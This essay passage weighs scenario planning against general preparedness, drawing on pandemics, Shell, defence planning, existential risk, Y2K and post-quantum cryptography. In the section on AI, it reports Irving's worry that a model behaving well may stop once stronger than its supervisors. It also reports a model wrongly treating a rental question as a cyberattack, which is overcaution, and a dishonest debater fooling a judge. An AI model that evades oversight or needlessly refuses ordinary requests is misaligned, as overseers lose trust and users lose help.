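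Two other vaccines help separate the contributions. CureVac, a German company, used mRNA and the same spike design but did not chemically modify the mRNA as the other two companies had. Its vaccine was only 48% effective, though it also faced newer variants. The University of Oxford used a different general technology, a harmless virus to carry the instructions into cells, and left the spike in its natural form. Its vaccine was about 70% effective in the first analysis. The Oxford team had already tested a MERS vaccine of the same type in people.

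So neither mRNA nor the stabilised spike was necessary for a useful vaccine, but each of these groups relied on both a reusable technology and earlier knowledge of coronaviruses. HIV researchers lacked the equivalent knowledge. By 2020 they had spent more than 30 years looking for a vaccine and still didn't know what to put in it, and faster manufacturing would not have solved that problem. If the 2020 pandemic had come from a virus family that nobody had studied, companies could have made mRNA just as fast, but they would not have known which protein it should encode.

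### Disease X and virus families

In 2018 the WHO added *Disease X* to its list of research priorities. The name stands for a future epidemic caused by a germ not yet known to infect people. Hallett notes that Covid-19 was a Disease X when it appeared. Such a label is a reminder that the planners' list is incomplete, like the catch-all column in the decision tables, but a laboratory can't use it to decide what to work on.

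In *prototype-pathogen* research, scientists choose one or two viruses from a family, work out which protein a vaccine should target, and test a candidate vaccine in people. If a relative of those viruses later causes an outbreak, they can adapt that work, as they adapted MERS research for Covid-19. Hallett cites an estimate that mammals and birds carry about 750,000 undiscovered viruses that could infect people. Nobody could make a vaccine for each, but preparing by family is more manageable because the viruses known to infect people belong to only a few dozen families.

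In 2024 the WHO reorganised its priorities around pathogen families instead of individual diseases. Governments and vaccine developers have also adopted the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The first Covid-19 vaccine took about 326 days from the release of the virus's genome to authorisation in Britain.

Support for this work is uneven. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Britain's health security agency, by contrast, published a list of 24 priority pathogen families that year, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* (2025) sets out how the government funds research on new and growing threats. The department updated that framework on 2 December 2026.

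Prototype research still depends on choosing the right virus families, and the next pandemic could come from one that received no money. Within a family, two viruses can differ so much that a vaccine design for one is little help with the other. Even a perfect design takes time to test and manufacture. In 2020 Moderna designed its vaccine in days, then spent most of the rest of the year on testing and production.

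### What Britain has changed

The government made some changes before the Inquiry reported. Its 2022 national risk assessment included more general pandemic scenarios, and its 2023 biological security strategy promised regular exercises and a system to monitor threats as they emerge. The Inquiry welcomed both but found that the strategy set too few deadlines. It recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios, holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and publishing the lessons, and keeping the essential parts of the test-and-trace system so that they could restart quickly.

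The government held a national exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. That November the Cabinet Office published *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), with a public dashboard of the government's progress, which it updated in November 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care has also responded to the Inquiry's later reports on healthcare, in *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026), and on vaccines and treatments, in *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026).

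Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026) reported in July on a newer recommendation from the Inquiry, for a pool of officials trained in emergency procurement, after the government wasted billions of pounds on protective equipment. Such a pool would be almost entirely general capacity, since people who can buy masks quickly and honestly could also buy generators or water pumps.

Dashboards, responses and exercises are necessary, but Britain had plenty of documents and exercises before 2020, so they don't prove that it is ready. A more demanding check would be to ask laboratories to switch to an unfamiliar virus without warning and measure how many tests a day they could run after ten days. The families of people who died have reason to want such proof, and Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* separately records whether the government is doing what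 the Inquiry asked.

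## Can work on specific scenarios build general capacity?

South Korea built up its laboratories to prepare for another MERS outbreak, and could then use them to test for Covid-19. Cases like this suggest that planners don't have to choose between scenarios and general capacity, because writing a scenario can show them which capacities they lack. This holds only if scenarios reveal gaps that planners would otherwise miss and filling those gaps also helps in other futures.

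The river town shows how this might work. The council plans to warn every household by phone, which looks like general capacity because most emergencies call for a warning. Then someone writes out what would happen in a four-day power cut. Home phones that plug into a router stop at once, and the mobile masts go down when their batteries run out. The council learns that it needs a warning system that works without electricity, such as volunteers who knock on doors. They would also help in a flood, or if someone took control of the phone system. The exercise is worth an afternoon even if nobody thinks a four-day power cut is likely.

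### Scenario planning at Shell

In 1965 the oil company Royal Dutch Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. In *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), Pierre Wack, who ran the company's scenario work in the 1970s, describes the scenario planning that replaced it. The planners' early attempts were of little use. In France they combined two obvious uncertainties, natural gas supply and government policy on oil imports, and got four futures that didn't help anyone make decisions.

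Wack's team made progress when they asked what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but couldn't usefully spend all the revenue it could bring in. Indonesia needed the money but had much smaller reserves. The team found no country with both ample oil and a use for all the revenue, so none had a good reason to pump as much as the rich countries expected to buy. The planners concluded that a supply crisis was coming and that only its timing, its size and people's reactions were uncertain. Wack called such events *predetermined*, meaning their causes have already happened. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, the towns downstream will flood within days.

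In 1972 Shell's planners showed managers a "three-miracles" scenario, which set out what would have to happen for business to continue as usual. Explorers would have to find large reserves in every oil region at once, producers would have to be happy to use up their oil, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. No more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the warning. The planners' 1973 scenarios included two in which the crisis came five or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early, but the oil embargo began that October.

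Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies did, although admirers often credit it with foreseeing the crisis. Both had worked at Shell, one on the scenario team, and they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of its scenario work. They think scenarios about a particular project or country led directly to better decisions, while the global ones helped only indirectly.

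Some of that indirect help was general capacity. Shell built a model of the world's energy markets for its 2007 scenarios. The model did not predict the 2008 financial crisis, the American shale gas boom or Germany's faster move to renewable energy after Fukushima. But the team had already used it to trace the effects of a deep recession, and could present recession scenarios to Shell's executives within days after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The team's ability to work out consequences quickly was useful even though the model had not predicted the crisis.

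When Shell's planners offered three scenarios, managers tended to treat the middle one as the best guess, so from 1989 the planners usually offered two. Managers also clung to scenarios once they knew them well, and the planners had to keep replacing them.

### From fifteen conflicts to seven tasks

Defence planners have a more explicit method, called *capabilities-based planning*. Paul Davis of RAND set it out for the Pentagon in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). He listed 15 possible conflicts by name only, then looked for difficult tasks that came up in several of them and reduced the list to seven. Finally, he broke each task into the components it needs.

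| Stage | Examples from Davis |
|---|---|
| 15 conflicts | Iraq invades Kuwait and Saudi Arabia; Russia threatens or invades the Baltic states; the United States attacks drug traffickers in Latin America |
| 7 tasks | Stop an invading army quickly; destroy mobile missile launchers; end the killing in a small conflict |
| Components of stopping an army | Bring in forces and supplies; set up command and surveillance; suppress or evade air defences; attack the army |

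Planners can then put numbers on the components. Suppose the aim is to stop the army from the air within 100 kilometres. An army advancing 35 kilometres a day covers that distance in just under three days, and one advancing 70 kilometres a day in about a day and a half. If American forces need five days to suppress the air defences, even the slower army will have gone 175 kilometres before the aircraft can attack it. Commanders therefore can't wait until a war starts to set up a joint headquarters. This conclusion came from studying particular wars, but it holds for many possible invaders, so the headquarters is fairly general capacity.

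Davis was reacting against the American practice, dating from the 1960s, of sizing forces for one or two detailed scenarios. This worked tolerably well during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union was a threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and forces that were ready for it could do many other things. In the 1990s planners replaced the Soviet scenario with simultaneous wars against Iraq and North Korea. These were supposed to be illustrations, but planners came to treat them as the wars that mattered, much as British officials later treated influenza. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise blames reliance on single scenarios more than planning for particular threats.

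A longer list doesn't guarantee that planners will find the right capacities. One of Davis's 15 conflicts was an American invasion to change the regime of a hostile state, and the United States invaded Iraq for that purpose in March 2003. His seven tasks didn't include policing and governing a country afterwards, which took years longer than the invasion. Davis offered the list only as an illustration, and he was writing about forces sent abroad to fight. But the example shows that planners can have the right scenario and still miss a capacity if they end the scenario too early.

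### All-hazards emergency management

For much of the Cold War, American civil defence officials planned for nuclear attack, while floods and storms did most of the actual damage. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which the government created in 1979, promoted an *all-hazards* approach instead. A town writes one basic plan for the jobs that most emergencies require, and adds short sections on what is special about each hazard. The river town's council could sort the jobs like this:

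| Job | Flood | Chemical spill | Four-day power cut | Heatwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn every household | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open a shelter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move people who can't drive | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supply backup power | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pump out water | Yes | No | No | No |
| Identify a chemical | No | Yes | No | No |

The top three jobs clearly belong in the basic plan and the bottom two in the special sections. A council that had planned only for floods would still have covered five of the six jobs, which seems to support the view that one good plan builds general capacity.

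But the table makes the council look better prepared than it is. In a flood, a shelter has to be on high ground. After a chemical spill, staff have to be able to seal it against outside air, and in a heatwave they have to keep it cool. A hilltop sports hall with large windows and no air conditioning would be suitable only for the flood. Listing "shelter" as a capacity hides these differences, and the council finds them only by checking the hall against each scenario.

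Emergency managers have also concentrated on one kind of danger. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government made terrorism its priority, so most of the emergency scenarios mentioned earlier were about terrorists. In principle, much of that preparation should help in a hurricane, since terrorist attacks and hurricanes can both require officials to evacuate a city and shelter its residents. But when Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in August 2005, officials at every level struggled to do either.

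A lack of scenarios was not the main reason, because in July 2004 officials had rehearsed a fictional Hurricane Pam striking the same city. They expected many residents without cars to be left behind, but had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina arrived. Britain's exercises before Covid-19 also revealed gaps that were not filled in time.

### What the experiments found

These histories can't show what the same people would have done without scenarios. Experiments can, at least for small decisions.

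Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Everyone used a computer tool to explore a wide range of options, but one group saw the uncertainty presented as scenarios and the other saw it presented as forecasts. The scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, seemingly largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

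The researchers had hoped for a result closer to the claim about missing capacities. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Columbia Climate School's project description, describes an experiment in which participants would set catch limits for an imaginary fishery while scientists disagreed about how many fish it could sustain. One adaptive strategy would meet the participants' conflicting goals under most assumptions, but it would not be among their initial options. The researchers predicted that scenarios would make people more likely to find it. In the published results, the two groups explored the options in similar ways but made different choices. Scenarios therefore improved people's choices without clearly improving their search, though the tool may have helped both groups search so well that scenarios could add little.

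Attention to the worst case also isn't always an advantage. In the maximin example, it led the health ministry to leave its research fund in the bank.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied company executives, government planners and other experts whose advice would inform real decisions. They ran day-long workshops for a state transport department, a port and a federal transport agency in the United States. Each expert gave an opinion on possible investments before seeing any scenario, spent the morning on one scenario describing the next 30 years, and then heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

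At the federal agency, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. Their options ran from paying for specific projects to setting aside money without naming any project.

| Option | Share of choices before | Share after several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2. | 15% | 15% |
| 3. | 12% | 23% |
| 4. Money for that kind of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

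This is the most direct evidence that work on scenarios can move people towards general capacity, but it is weak because the workshops had no control group. A day of discussion with other experts might have had the same effect without scenarios. The questionnaire also told the experts how flexible each option was, and they still chose the least flexible one half the time.

Experts in the port workshop changed 71% of their judgements after a morning session in which each group worked on a single scenario. When a group had rated an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of its members' changes favoured the investment, and when it had rated the investment wasteful, 69% went against it. So working on one scenario for a few hours tended to make people favour whatever suited that scenario. The result is partly circular because the experts supplied the ratings themselves, but it fits what happened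 to the Pentagon's planners over a decade.

Experts who were most certain beforehand changed their minds least, so scenarios may have the least effect on the people who need them most. At the port, these experts revised only 37% of the judgements they had been sure of.

In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) used two experiments and interviews with experts to study what kind of scenario helps most. The experts found scenarios written as stories easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a problem includes. They found scenarios derived from computer models, like those RDM analysts use, better for weighing tradeoffs and choosing. In the experiments, people liked descriptions that combined several model inputs into one, as long as the inputs were similar. For example, the river town's council might accept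 a single measure combining rain and melting snow, but not one combining rain and interest rates.

All these studies measured what people chose or preferred, and none followed the decisions long enough to see how they turned out. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 evaluations of scenario work and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that people often claim. Lempert, who works in this field himself, helped write the review. It found only one study that measured the performance of organisations. In that study, firms that used scenarios made higher profits in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful firms may simply be more likely to do scenario planning.

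### Why detailed stories mislead

A scenario can distort the judgement it is meant to improve. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the forecasters gave it an average probability of 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combined scenario easier to believe.

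If detail has this effect, writing a scenario could make planners too sure of it. Writing several might counteract that, but earlier experiments had conflicting results. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker in which business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, suggesting they had become less confident. In a 1996 study by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, psychology students who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group. The business students were forecasting matters they knew well, such as their own firms' profit margins, while the psychology students were forecasting things like world population decades ahead. Schoemaker's study also had no control group. In the port workshop, average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%.

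Scenario writers also tend to stay close to what already worries them. An examination of 20 American national security studies, cited in the European Environment Agency's review, found that all of them mostly extrapolated current concerns. A separate comparison of 22 scenario studies found that none of those based on formal models included a surprise. Scenarios like these will mainly reveal missing capacities for dangers people already know about. Those capacities may still help with other dangers, as South Korea's laboratories did.

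### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, uses scenarios to test individual policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, written by Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo in October 2025, describes the method. Someone proposing a policy writes a plausible story in which people try it and it makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interest. Turner and Kokotajlo think many proposals fail this test, some because they are little more than appealing words and others because they work only if a rival government behaves better than it has reason to.

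One of their examples comes from a scenario they were writing, in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI that could program better than any human. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder unless each country could check that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for checking did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They say this changed what they think governments should do now.

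This is a clear case of a specific scenario revealing a missing capacity. The capacity is also useful beyond the scenario, since the same technology could help enforce a limit on the size of AI systems or a ban on some military uses. It would do little if the two governments didn't want any agreement. The scenario helped expose this gap even though arms control negotiators have worried about verification for decades. Turner and Kokotajlo follow AI policy closely, but they say they had left verification out of their plan until they wrote the steps down in order.

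The method can also lead people to reject a useful policy. In another example, a company has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may not be safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law making AI companies pay for the harm they cause would do little at that point. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that it might do more in a different future, such as one where criminals misuse AI. For modest proposals like this one, they suggest finding a scenario where the policy matters and asking how likely that scenario is.

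They acknowledge that a scenario has to follow one path and doesn't show readers which details the argument depends on. They also warn that writers can become more confident while still confused about the parts they glossed over, and can fixate on one story even though their best guess may be unlikely. They therefore recommend writing several scenarios and choosing policies that also work in other plausible futures. Even a convincing story shows only that a policy could work. One reader objected to the assumption that governments follow their interests, since a leader may act out of pride after a public insult.

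Others start from a set of AI scenarios, as Shell did with oil. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six major uncertainties into five futures. It leaves government policy out of all five so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also has five scenarios. After that project, the think tank called for three capacities: more technical experts in government, faster ways to revise policy, and better foresight.

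All three sound useful, but they are broad enough that a committee could have listed them without scenarios. A government could test what its scenarios add by asking two teams to list missing capacities and giving the scenarios to only one. If only that team listed things like door-to-door volunteers or verification technology, the scenarios would have been worth the effort.

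## When does a foreseeable danger need its own plan, and how much should it get?

A government that writes scenarios will usually find more dangers than it can afford to plan for, so it has to decide which need their own staff and money and which it can leave to general capacity. The case for a separate plan is strongest when the first mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

### No second attempt

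In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined such risks as dangers that could destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A world war or global recession doesn't qualify, however terrible, if people could eventually recover from it.

His argument starts from how people normally learn to manage a danger. After a bridge collapses or a disease spreads, they limit the damage and do something differently next time. This works only if the survivors can still change course. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to do that, so waiting to see what happens is useless. This much is hard to dispute, and even Wildavsky, who championed trial and error, made an exception for irreversible harms.

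Bostrom's next premise is that smaller disasters are a poor guide to the largest ones. Epidemics, earthquakes and wars shaped our institutions and fears, but even the worst of them did not decide humanity's long-term fate. This premise is easier to dispute, because people can sometimes learn about a disaster without living through it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, but they knew enough about nuclear reactions to calculate that the fire would not spread.

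The last premise is that existential dangers are likely enough to be worth the cost of preventing. Bostrom's subjective opinion was that putting their combined probability below 25% would be misguided. He also ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability, and put the deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanorobots first. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets switched off. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion, but a government that had relied on it in 2002 might have spent most of its money for prevention on defences against such robots, which still don't exist.

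If all the premises hold, people have to prevent these catastrophes, because they can't recover from them. Some of that prevention can be general. The river town's reserve fund is no use once everyone is dead, but a team of scientists who look for new hazards is general capacity that works beforehand. Bostrom recommended both general work, such as promoting peace and international cooperation, and specific work, such as tracking asteroids and setting up a watchdog for risky physics experiments.

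### Evidence that comes too late

Geoffrey Irving (2026) makes a related argument about AI in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and now works at Resolution, a research organisation. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. He expects several of the most basic disputes about AI safety to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

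Bostrom argues that people can't learn from the catastrophe because it has already destroyed them or their future. Irving thinks they may fail to learn in time even while they are alive and watching closely, because the systems they can study differ from the stronger ones that matter. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he predicted a "phase shift" as AI passes human ability. Companies now train models that are weaker than people in many ways, so people can still check much of the work. A model that behaves well under those conditions may stop doing so once it is stronger than its supervisors.

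Irving gave an example from his time at Google DeepMind. His team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did this fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving replied that a much newer model had just treated a mundane question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. These examples show that good behaviour in one area doesn't always carry over to another, but they are weak evidence about how large the shift will be when models pass human ability.

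Some of Irving's own work suggests that people can learn a little in advance. At OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who ran experiments in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who didn't know it. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that the honest debater couldn't find the flaw. The same problem could affect plans to have AI systems supervise each other, and Barnes found it using only human debaters. But Irving says nobody has a good solution yet, and other problems may not show up in small experiments.

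In the earlier comparison between building a defence and waiting for a warning, Irving's view amounts to setting q, the chance that the warning comes too late, close to 1. The 10 spent on keeping the option to build would then almost certainly be wasted. If he is right about the evidence, this is a reason to act early, but it doesn't by itself show which action to take.

### Predictable surprises

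Other disasters come with plenty of warning, and people still don't prepare. Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call these *predictable surprises*. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006) defines them as events that catch an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate them.

Bazerman's main example from the past is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. In 1994 hijackers tried to turn an Air France plane into a missile aimed at the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 the American government learned of a plot to hijack eleven airliners and crash a light plane full of explosives into CIA headquarters. Official reports had described poor screening at American airports. Bazerman accepts that nobody knew which planes the terrorists would use or which buildings they would hit, but he thinks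 the government knew enough to act. He estimates that sealing every cockpit door would have cost about $1 billion.

He blames several things. People expect their own future to go better than the evidence suggests, and they care too little about distant harm. They also judge harm they cause more severely than harm they allow. When researchers asked people about a vaccine against a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, many would not accept a single death from the vaccine, even if refusing it meant five more deaths overall. In government, each agency may hold part of the information while none has the job of preventing the disaster. Leaders get little credit for averting something the public had never heard of, and industries that would have to pay for prevention lobby against it.

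Bazerman and Watkins divide prevention into recognising a threat, giving it priority and mobilising resources. A specific plan can help with all three, at least by making someone responsible for them. But preparation doesn't always need a scenario written for the particular danger. Fortune called Hurricane Katrina the most predictable and predicted disaster in recent memory, yet Shell evacuated its 51-storey building in New Orleans using an ordinary contingency plan.

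The weakness of the idea is that it relies on hindsight. Suppose an agency receives 200 serious warnings a year and two come true. Afterwards both look like predictable surprises, but acting on every warning at $1 billion each would have cost $200 billion. The British officials who neglected coronaviruses before 2020 also had other dangers to consider. Bazerman's best answer is that one measure can address a whole class of warnings. A sealed cockpit door would have made several of the hijacking plots harder, whatever the target.

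### One catastrophic column

In the worked table of three programmes, general capacity scored 60 in the future where someone releases a pathogen, on the assumption that a good emergency service and a reserve fund would cope fairly well. If the pathogen would instead do catastrophic damage without a detailed government plan for it, the two programmes that lack such a plan score −200 in that future, and the other scores stay the same.

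| | Engineered pathogen | Sudden job loss | Broken encryption | Slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen plan | 90 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Jobs plan | −200 | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| General capacity | −200 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Before the change, the pathogen plan had the higher expected score only if the pathogen's probability was above about 47%, with the remaining probability spread evenly across the other scenarios. That threshold is now about 8%. It falls to about 3% if slow change is the only other scenario, and rises to about 12% if broken encryption is the only other one.

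The officials who put the chance of a pathogen at 2% and 15% can no longer ignore their disagreement, because the 8% threshold lies between their estimates. Previously, general capacity came out ahead at both figures.

| Rule | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst score) | Pathogen plan 20, general capacity −200 | Pathogen plan |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | Pathogen plan 60, general capacity 290 | Pathogen plan |
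| Average | Pathogen plan 45, general capacity −7.5 | Pathogen plan |
| Robust satisficing (futures at 50 or above) | General capacity 3, pathogen plan 1 | General capacity |

The last rule picks general capacity because a fixed threshold ignores how far a score falls below it. Making the pathogen a thousand times worse would leave the count at three against one. The domain criterion, which counts the futures where each policy does best, also ignores how badly a policy does in the others, and it still favours general capacity.

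This matters because RDM analysts often count futures. They can guard against the problem by first rejecting any policy that falls below some disastrous level, which here would leave only the pathogen plan. They can also count probability assignments instead of futures, and check how often each policy's *expected* score reaches 50. If the pathogen's probability could be anywhere from 10% to 65%, general capacity's expected score never reaches 50, while the pathogen plan's does whenever the probability is at least a third.

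Maximin has a different weakness. If the pathogen plan fails one time in ten, its worst possible result is also −200, so maximin gives no reason to prefer it to general capacity. Bostrom noted that maximin becomes absurd if no action can rule out extinction, because everyone should then act as if extinction were coming and, he concluded, spend the remaining time partying.

Bostrom proposed *Maxipok*, the rule of maximising the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning one that avoids existential disaster. It is also a kind of satisficing, but it uses probabilities. If −200 stood for an existential disaster, Maxipok would require the pathogen plan at any probability of that disaster above zero, even one in a billion, and so give up about 27 points on average in the other futures. Bostrom presented it only as a rule of thumb, and it needs that qualification when probabilities are small.

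### What makes a separate plan worthwhile

Let D be how much better the specific plan does than general capacity if the danger comes, and C how much worse it does on average if the danger doesn't come. With p as the probability of the danger, the plan has the higher expected score when:

p / (1 − p) > C / D

In the original table, D was 30 and C was about 27, so the danger had to be nearly 50% likely. The catastrophe raises D to 290 but doesn't change C.

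Severe or irreversible harm therefore favours a specific plan, because it can make D large. But D also depends on what general capacity would achieve. If general capacity averted the catastrophe half the time and still scored 60 when it did, the switching point would rise from 8% to about 14%. Bostrom notes that measures for containing ordinary epidemics, such as monitoring and rehearsed quarantines, would also reduce the risk from the worst ones. A government with these measures might need only a small additional plan for an engineered pathogen.

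The danger must also be identifiable, because nobody can design a remedy for something they can't describe. Bostrom's list of ways to go extinct includes "Something unforeseen", which could be as bad as anything else on the list. No specific plan can address it, so D is zero.

Lead time matters too, because a government can't wait for a trigger if the remedy takes ten years and the warning gives two.

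A plan against a very unlikely danger can also be worthwhile if it is cheap, because C is then small. Asteroid tracking, for example, takes little money away from anything else, and it can find an asteroid decades before it arrives, which no fund or emergency crew could do.

### The year 2000 repairs

Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save scarce memory. On 1 January 2000 their programs might read "00" as 1900, and a bank's computer could then charge a century of interest. The American programmer Bob Bemer had warned about this in print by 1971, but most organisations left the repairs until the late 1990s. Estimates of worldwide spending on the repairs range from about $300 billion to $600 billion.

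The Y2K problem was easy to identify because everyone knew the date. General capacity would not have fixed it, because an emergency crew can't rewrite a payroll program. Large organisations needed years to check all their software, and the deadline could not move.

The severity is harder to judge. People could have fixed most of the individual faults within hours or days, but they would have appeared together. Suppose a company can repair two programs a day. If 40 programs fail at scattered times over a year, each is down for about half a day, but if all 40 fail on the same morning, the last one is down for 20 days, and no other company has staff to lend.

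Very little went wrong in the end, though some faults did harm. In Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received incorrect estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome before anyone noticed in May.

The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had defended precaution with Simon Grant, thought much of the money had been wasted. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005) he argued that many organisations could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it. Countries and small firms that had done little to prepare had few serious problems, perhaps partly because they relied less on computers or used software that others had already repaired. The two views are compatible, since advance repairs made sense for a power company or a bank but much less for a corner shop's till. A government can apply these conditions to each system separately instead of to the year 2000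 problem as a whole.

### Encryption and the quantum computer

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to calculate, could break the main methods people use to exchange secret keys and sign messages online. Nobody had built such a machine when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers to propose replacements for those methods in 2016. NIST published its first three *post-quantum* standards in August 2024, after almost eight years of public testing.

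The long lead time is the best argument for having started early. An attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test, which adds the years the data must stay secret to the years it will take to replace the encryption. If the total is more than the years until someone can break the old system, it is already too late to protect everything.

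For example, suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 8, and a machine that can break the current encryption is 15 years away. Records the hospital sends between years 5 and 8 could be decrypted while they are still sensitive. If the machine arrives after only 6 years, even records from the past four years are at risk, and nothing the hospital does now can protect copies an attacker already has.

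In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, working independently with AI models it had not released, had discovered weaknesses in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. These weaknesses are not new, since they come from the mathematics behind those methods. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematical principles. Both companies promptly told the American government and are withholding their methods.

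The plan for quantum computers also protected against new mathematics because NIST chose to replace the vulnerable mathematics itself. A plan to detect or restrict quantum computers would have addressed the original danger but offered no protection against new mathematics.

The early start also gave people something to switch to. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now but are now aiming for the first half of 2027. Three days before their announcement, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) recorded the support of eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, for the American government's call to speed up the change. If NIST had begun its search in December 2026, a process of the same length would not have ended until 2034.

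No attacker has yet tested the plan by using these weaknesses. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and Derek Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads their statement as a strong sign that cryptography is not about to collapse. Many organisations still have to find out where they use the old methods before they can replace them.

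It was also uncertain whether the new methods would withstand AI. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported in July that an AI model helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a method of signing messages designed to resist quantum computers. No live system was at risk. In 2022 two researchers had broken another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If NIST had chosen a replacement quickly and without public testing, it might have chosen one of these.

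NIST also avoided relying on a single idea. Two of its first three standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the third uses a different approach. In 2025 it chose a backup for exchanging keys that doesn't depend on lattices. This response diversity within a specific plan gives some protection against a discovery nobody has predicted.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because people are choosing new methods now and can test them properly. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on. No replacement would help then, and a government would need general capacity such as paper records, cash and couriers.

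This history also shows a gap in the worked table. General capacity led by 40 points in the broken encryption future partly because nobody had offered the government an encryption plan. An agency that compares general capacity only with plans for other dangers will overrate it.

### When every catastrophe wants the budget

The same arithmetic that favours a plan against catastrophe can justify almost any plan, because someone who wants money for a less likely danger need only describe a worse one. At −200, the pathogen plan needed a probability of about 8%. At −2,000 it needs 1.3%, and at −20,000 about 0.13%.

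Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives the example of Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and then left mathematical research to work on AI safety. The reasoning, as Gowers sets it out, is that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. American regulators typically value preventing one expected death at more than $10 million. By that standard the work would be worth over $80 trillion, well over half of what the world produces in a year.

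The multiplication is correct, but nobody knows whether a particular project would cut the risk by 0.1%, by a ten-thousandth of that, or not at all. Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he was unsure how worried to be. Uncertainty like his seems to justify paying for some research but not spending trillions.

David Krueger (2026), who runs a non-profit concerned with AI risk, argues that reducing the risk of extinction should be an overriding priority because all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Those efforts would be meaningless in that case, but this doesn't show that reducing extinction risk should override them. If the chance of extinction is 10%, they keep their value in the other 90% of cases, so how much to spend on each still depends on what another pound would achieve.

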